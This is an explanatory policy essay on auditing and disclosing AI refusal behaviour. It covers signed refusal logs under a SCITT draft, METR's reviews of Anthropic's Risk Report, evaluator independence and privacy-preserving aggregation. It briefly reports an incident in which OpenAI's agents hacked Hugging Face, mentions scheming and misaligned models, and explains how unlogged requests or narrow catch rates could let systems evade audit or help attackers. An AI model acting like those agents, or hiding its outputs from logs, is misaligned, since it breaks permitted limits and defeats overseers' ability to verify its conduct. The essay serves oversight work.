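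In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Agencies would then restrict refusals directly, while the public would still have no record of which refusals vendors had removed.

The newest federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they know which standards to apply.

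The accord doesn't explain how auditors should do their reviews, according to *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by Reuters. Nothing announced so far would require the standards to cover refusals. The public may not see the details of federal testing either. In August, the White House declined to publish the framework for evaluating AI models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to a headline in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

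Governments without a legal right to test a model depend on the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Later that month, Kelly (2026) cited reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK AI Security Institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

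### How signed refusal records would work

Even when the law clearly requires reporting, the regulator relies on the company's own logs. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a way to make those logs harder to alter. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for discussion among the engineers who set internet standards. It has no official standing and expires on February 3, 2027. Kamimura wrote it partly in response to the January 2026 Grok scandal, when outsiders couldn't check whether the safeguards xAI described were working.

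The records would work like this:

1. When a request arrives, the AI system creates an "attempt" record before any safety check begins. The record has a time, a unique number, the system's identity, the type of input and a digital fingerprint of the prompt. It must not contain the prompt itself.
2. After the system decides what to do, it creates one outcome record: denied, generated or error. This record carries the number of the attempt it belongs to. A denial can also include a risk category and a reason.
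3. The system signs both records with a secret key, so anyone can later detect a change to them.
4. It sends them to an outside log that can add entries but not edit or delete them. The log returns a receipt for each one.
5. An auditor checks the signatures and receipts, confirms that the two records share the same number, and confirms that the outcome doesn't come before the request.

The order of the first two steps matters because a system that recorded requests only after the safety check could log the ones it refused and omit the ones it should have refused but didn't.

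An auditor can also test the whole log with a simple sum:

attempts = denials + generations + errors

Suppose a week's log has 10 million attempts, 90,000 denials, 9,880,000 generations and 29,000 errors. The outcomes add up to 9,999,000, so 1,000 attempts have no recorded outcome. Some may still be in progress, but the auditor knows which ones to ask about.

With these records, a company could prove to a court that it had logged the refusal of a particular request by a particular time. It would also struggle to alter the records after a scandal. This protection is weaker in the draft's most basic setup, which allows the company to send its records to the outside log only once a day, because staff could change records before sending them.

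### What signed records can't prove

The biggest limitation is that a system can answer a request without logging it. As Kamimura acknowledges, the sum still balances if both the attempt and the outcome are missing. Signed records also can't reveal cheating if the company and the operator of the outside log work together.

An auditor could partly fill this gap by secretly sending requests from ordinary accounts and then looking for their fingerprints in the log. If the system fails to log a share s of requests at random, the chance that at least one of n test requests is missing is:

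1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 1% of requests went unlogged, an auditor who sent 300 test requests would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing from the log. The same chance would take about 3,000 requests if 0.1% were unlogged. A company that hid only its worst failures would be harder to catch, because the auditor would have to send the kinds of request that produce them. The auditor would also need to know exactly what text the system fingerprints, since even one extra space changes the fingerprint.

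Signed records also don't show whether a refusal was right. The log would contain the same kind of entry for a blocked request to make a nerve agent and a blocked question about garden pesticides. The auditor couldn't tell the two apart by their fingerprints, and any risk category would come from the system that made the decision. The auditor could therefore use the records to count refusals, but not to calculate a catch rate or a false positive rate.

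The three outcomes are also too coarse for current AI products. Partial compliance and a fallback answer from a weaker model would presumably both count as generations. If a model declined in its own words, the system would have to classify the text as a refusal before it could log a denial. Otherwise, it could log the refusal as a generation.

The draft has fields for the model and the content policy behind each decision, but both are optional. Making them compulsory would be an easy improvement. If the policy label on biology requests changed at noon on August 6, an auditor would know when the rules had changed and could compare denials before and after. The label wouldn't describe the new policy, so the company would still need to publish a change log.

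### What METR learned from withheld examples

People who can read a developer's internal documents can judge things that can't be proved from logs. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers dangers such as misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, read the internal version.

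In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and training. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

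The review shows how redaction can change a reader's conclusions. Two careful readers could have used the same method and reached different views of Anthropic's monitoring because only one had seen the failures. The review wasn't about refusals, but the same thing could easily happen with them. A company might publish a 97% catch rate and withhold the failures as too dangerous to publish. That rate would be reassuring if the missed 3% were vague answers, but alarming if they were complete instructions for causing harm.

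Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they couldn't check Anthropic's claims against its data. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

The Risk Report also shows how a safeguard can fail without anyone deciding to change it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap that affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A duty to report deliberate changes wouldn't have revealed this gap any sooner. Regular tests of the live system might have, because the catch rate should drop suddenly when a classifier stops working.

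METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private reports differed here too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but readers couldn't tell whether the speedup was 1.2 or 1.97.

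A public summary of refusal tests could mislead in the same way. A result reported as "above our 90% threshold" could be 90.1% or 99.9%, so the summary should give at least a narrow range.

### Who controls what auditors publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise within days. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

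The companies were especially worried that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to a competitor. Possible precautions included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Another person told Reuters that information that companies want to protect can also be needed to judge a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions.

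*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports from new firms as they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can disclose large cuts.

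A company can influence a report without changing its conclusions. OpenAI removed private data from a report and changed its structure, tone and emphasis, according to *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*. The report covered an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

The company can also limit what an auditor investigates. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that METR's investigation of the incident had a scope agreed with OpenAI that excluded how the behavior arose in training. An audit of refusals could have the same weakness. If it covered only the public model, the auditor might correctly find strong safeguards and never see a version without them.

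On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If Anthropic can redact the most important findings, this power may have much the same effect as a veto.

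METR's right to disclose redactions makes this power less dangerous, because readers can learn whether the missing evidence matters even though they can't see it. For its November review, METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with such a statement.

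Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. He argues that some of these ties would require a financial auditor to recuse themselves.

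The criticism is strongest on authority, because a company can always end an invited auditor's access. It is weaker on the value of METR's findings, since METR published doubts about Anthropic's monitoring and its early warning threshold. Audits required by law, like those in Illinois, should make it harder for a company to dismiss every auditor, though it might still choose a friendly one. Miles Brundage, who leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors.

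Independent auditors would also need reliable methods. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found many open questions about the science of evaluation. To check refusals, an auditor would need to draw its own sample of live requests, regrade some of the company's results and test each reduced-refusal version of the model.

To check a retraining, an auditor would also need access to earlier versions of the model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wants outside assessors to examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data and the developer's responses to warning signs. Its proposal is about models that scheme against their developers, but this access would also let an auditor send the same prompts to a model before and after each round of training. If the model stopped refusing surveillance requests between two versions, the auditor could look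 for the training data that caused the change.

### Disclosures that could help attackers

The most serious objection to publishing more is that attackers will read it too. How much they gain depends on the figure. If a company discloses that its classifier catches 95% of harmful chemistry requests, an attacker learns that about one in 20 gets through. The attacker could have learned this by sending a few dozen requests, so the disclosure saves them some time and perhaps a banned account, but the public had no other way to get the figure.

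Narrower figures are riskier to publish. Attackers who saw catch rates of 99% for viruses and 70% for toxins would know to concentrate on toxins. A company could send those rates to a regulator immediately and publish only a combined rate for biology until it had fixed the weakness. It could then publish the old and new rates for toxins together.

Security researchers already use delays of this kind. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, generally gives a developer no more than 60 days to fix a security flaw in a public system before Transluce discloses it. The two can agree to extend this period if the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. Transluce may also permanently withhold details that would mainly help people do harm, such as instructions for making dangerous materials.

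Transluce doesn't automatically delay reports of other behavior, such as flattery or deception. It first considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. Under these criteria, there would be little reason to delay most disclosures about refusals. For example, learning that a model refuses 12% of harmless toxicology questions doesn't help attackers, but it does give toxicologists a reason to choose another model.

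If a company may delay disclosure until a flaw is "resolved", it can delay forever, so the deadline should be fixed in advance. Delay is also unsuitable for changes that harm users while they remain secret. If the weakened answers had stayed secret for sixty days, AI researchers could have published results that depended on them.

### Trade secrets

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why Anthropic doesn't publish everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. A false positive rate reveals neither kind of information.

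The objection is stronger for raw traffic counts, but the company could publish rates and give the counts to a regulator or auditor. If the rates come from a sample, the company would lose very little by publishing the sample size, which readers need to calculate the margin of error, and keeping total traffic private.

Auditors may need more sensitive material, such as the classifier's rules, the data behind a retraining or a list of government customers. It is best for companies to report this material confidentially and publish a summary, which should also describe what was left out. California already requires companies that redact their published safety documents to describe the nature of the redactions and justify them, as far as their reasons for secrecy allow, and to keep the originals for five years. Extending this rule to refusal figures would let investigators later compare the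 summary with the original figures.

Technology can sometimes reduce the need for trust. Testing a model through the company's API reveals the evaluators' prompts to the company, but if the company hands over the model, it risks losing its most valuable secret. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how AVERI avoided both problems when it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026. AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's model went into a secure computing environment that neither side could look inside. Both sides first approved the code that would run there and agreed on who would receive the results.

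The method worked, with some compromises. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the environment was secure. The model was also small enough to run on one chip. A test of refusals in a real product would have to include the system prompt and safeguard classifiers as well as the model.

AVERI gave the results of this test to Google in confidence and published no score, so the public learned nothing from it about Gemini's safety. The secure environment can protect the prompts and the model, but someone still has to require that results be published.

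### Users' privacy

Refusals can reveal sensitive things about the people who receive them, such as an illness, a crime or an abusive partner. Publishing individual requests would be unacceptable even with names removed, because people often identify themselves in what they write.

Fingerprints only partly protect users, because someone with access to the log could guess a prompt such as "how do I get abortion pills in Texas" and look for a match. If the record also had a code for the user, that person's other requests would be easy to find. Kamimura suggests limiting access to the log, limiting how fast anyone can search it, and deleting records after a time. Adding a random string to each fingerprint, as in the register of reduced-refusal versions, would protect users better if only the user and authorized auditors could see the string.

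Aggregation is usually enough to protect users' privacy in published figures. A company can report refusals by broad subject, country and quarter, and leave out any group with too few people. It also has to check that readers can't work out a small group's count by subtracting one figure from another. If it reported that 12 users in Luxembourg had refusals about self-harm and that 11 of them were adults, readers would know that exactly one was under 18.

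Auditors who measure catch rates have to read some real conversations, even if the published table contains only aggregate figures. The company can remove names and account details first, let auditors read the sample only on its own machines, and keep the sample as small as the required precision allows. Users should also know, before they type anything, that auditors may read their conversations.

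Aggregation can also weaken safety by hiding short failures. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests but stops working completely for one day, its quarterly average falls only to about 94%, which readers would probably take for normal variation. A company can avoid this by reporting the failure separately, with its date, duration and the topics affected. These details reveal nothing about any user.
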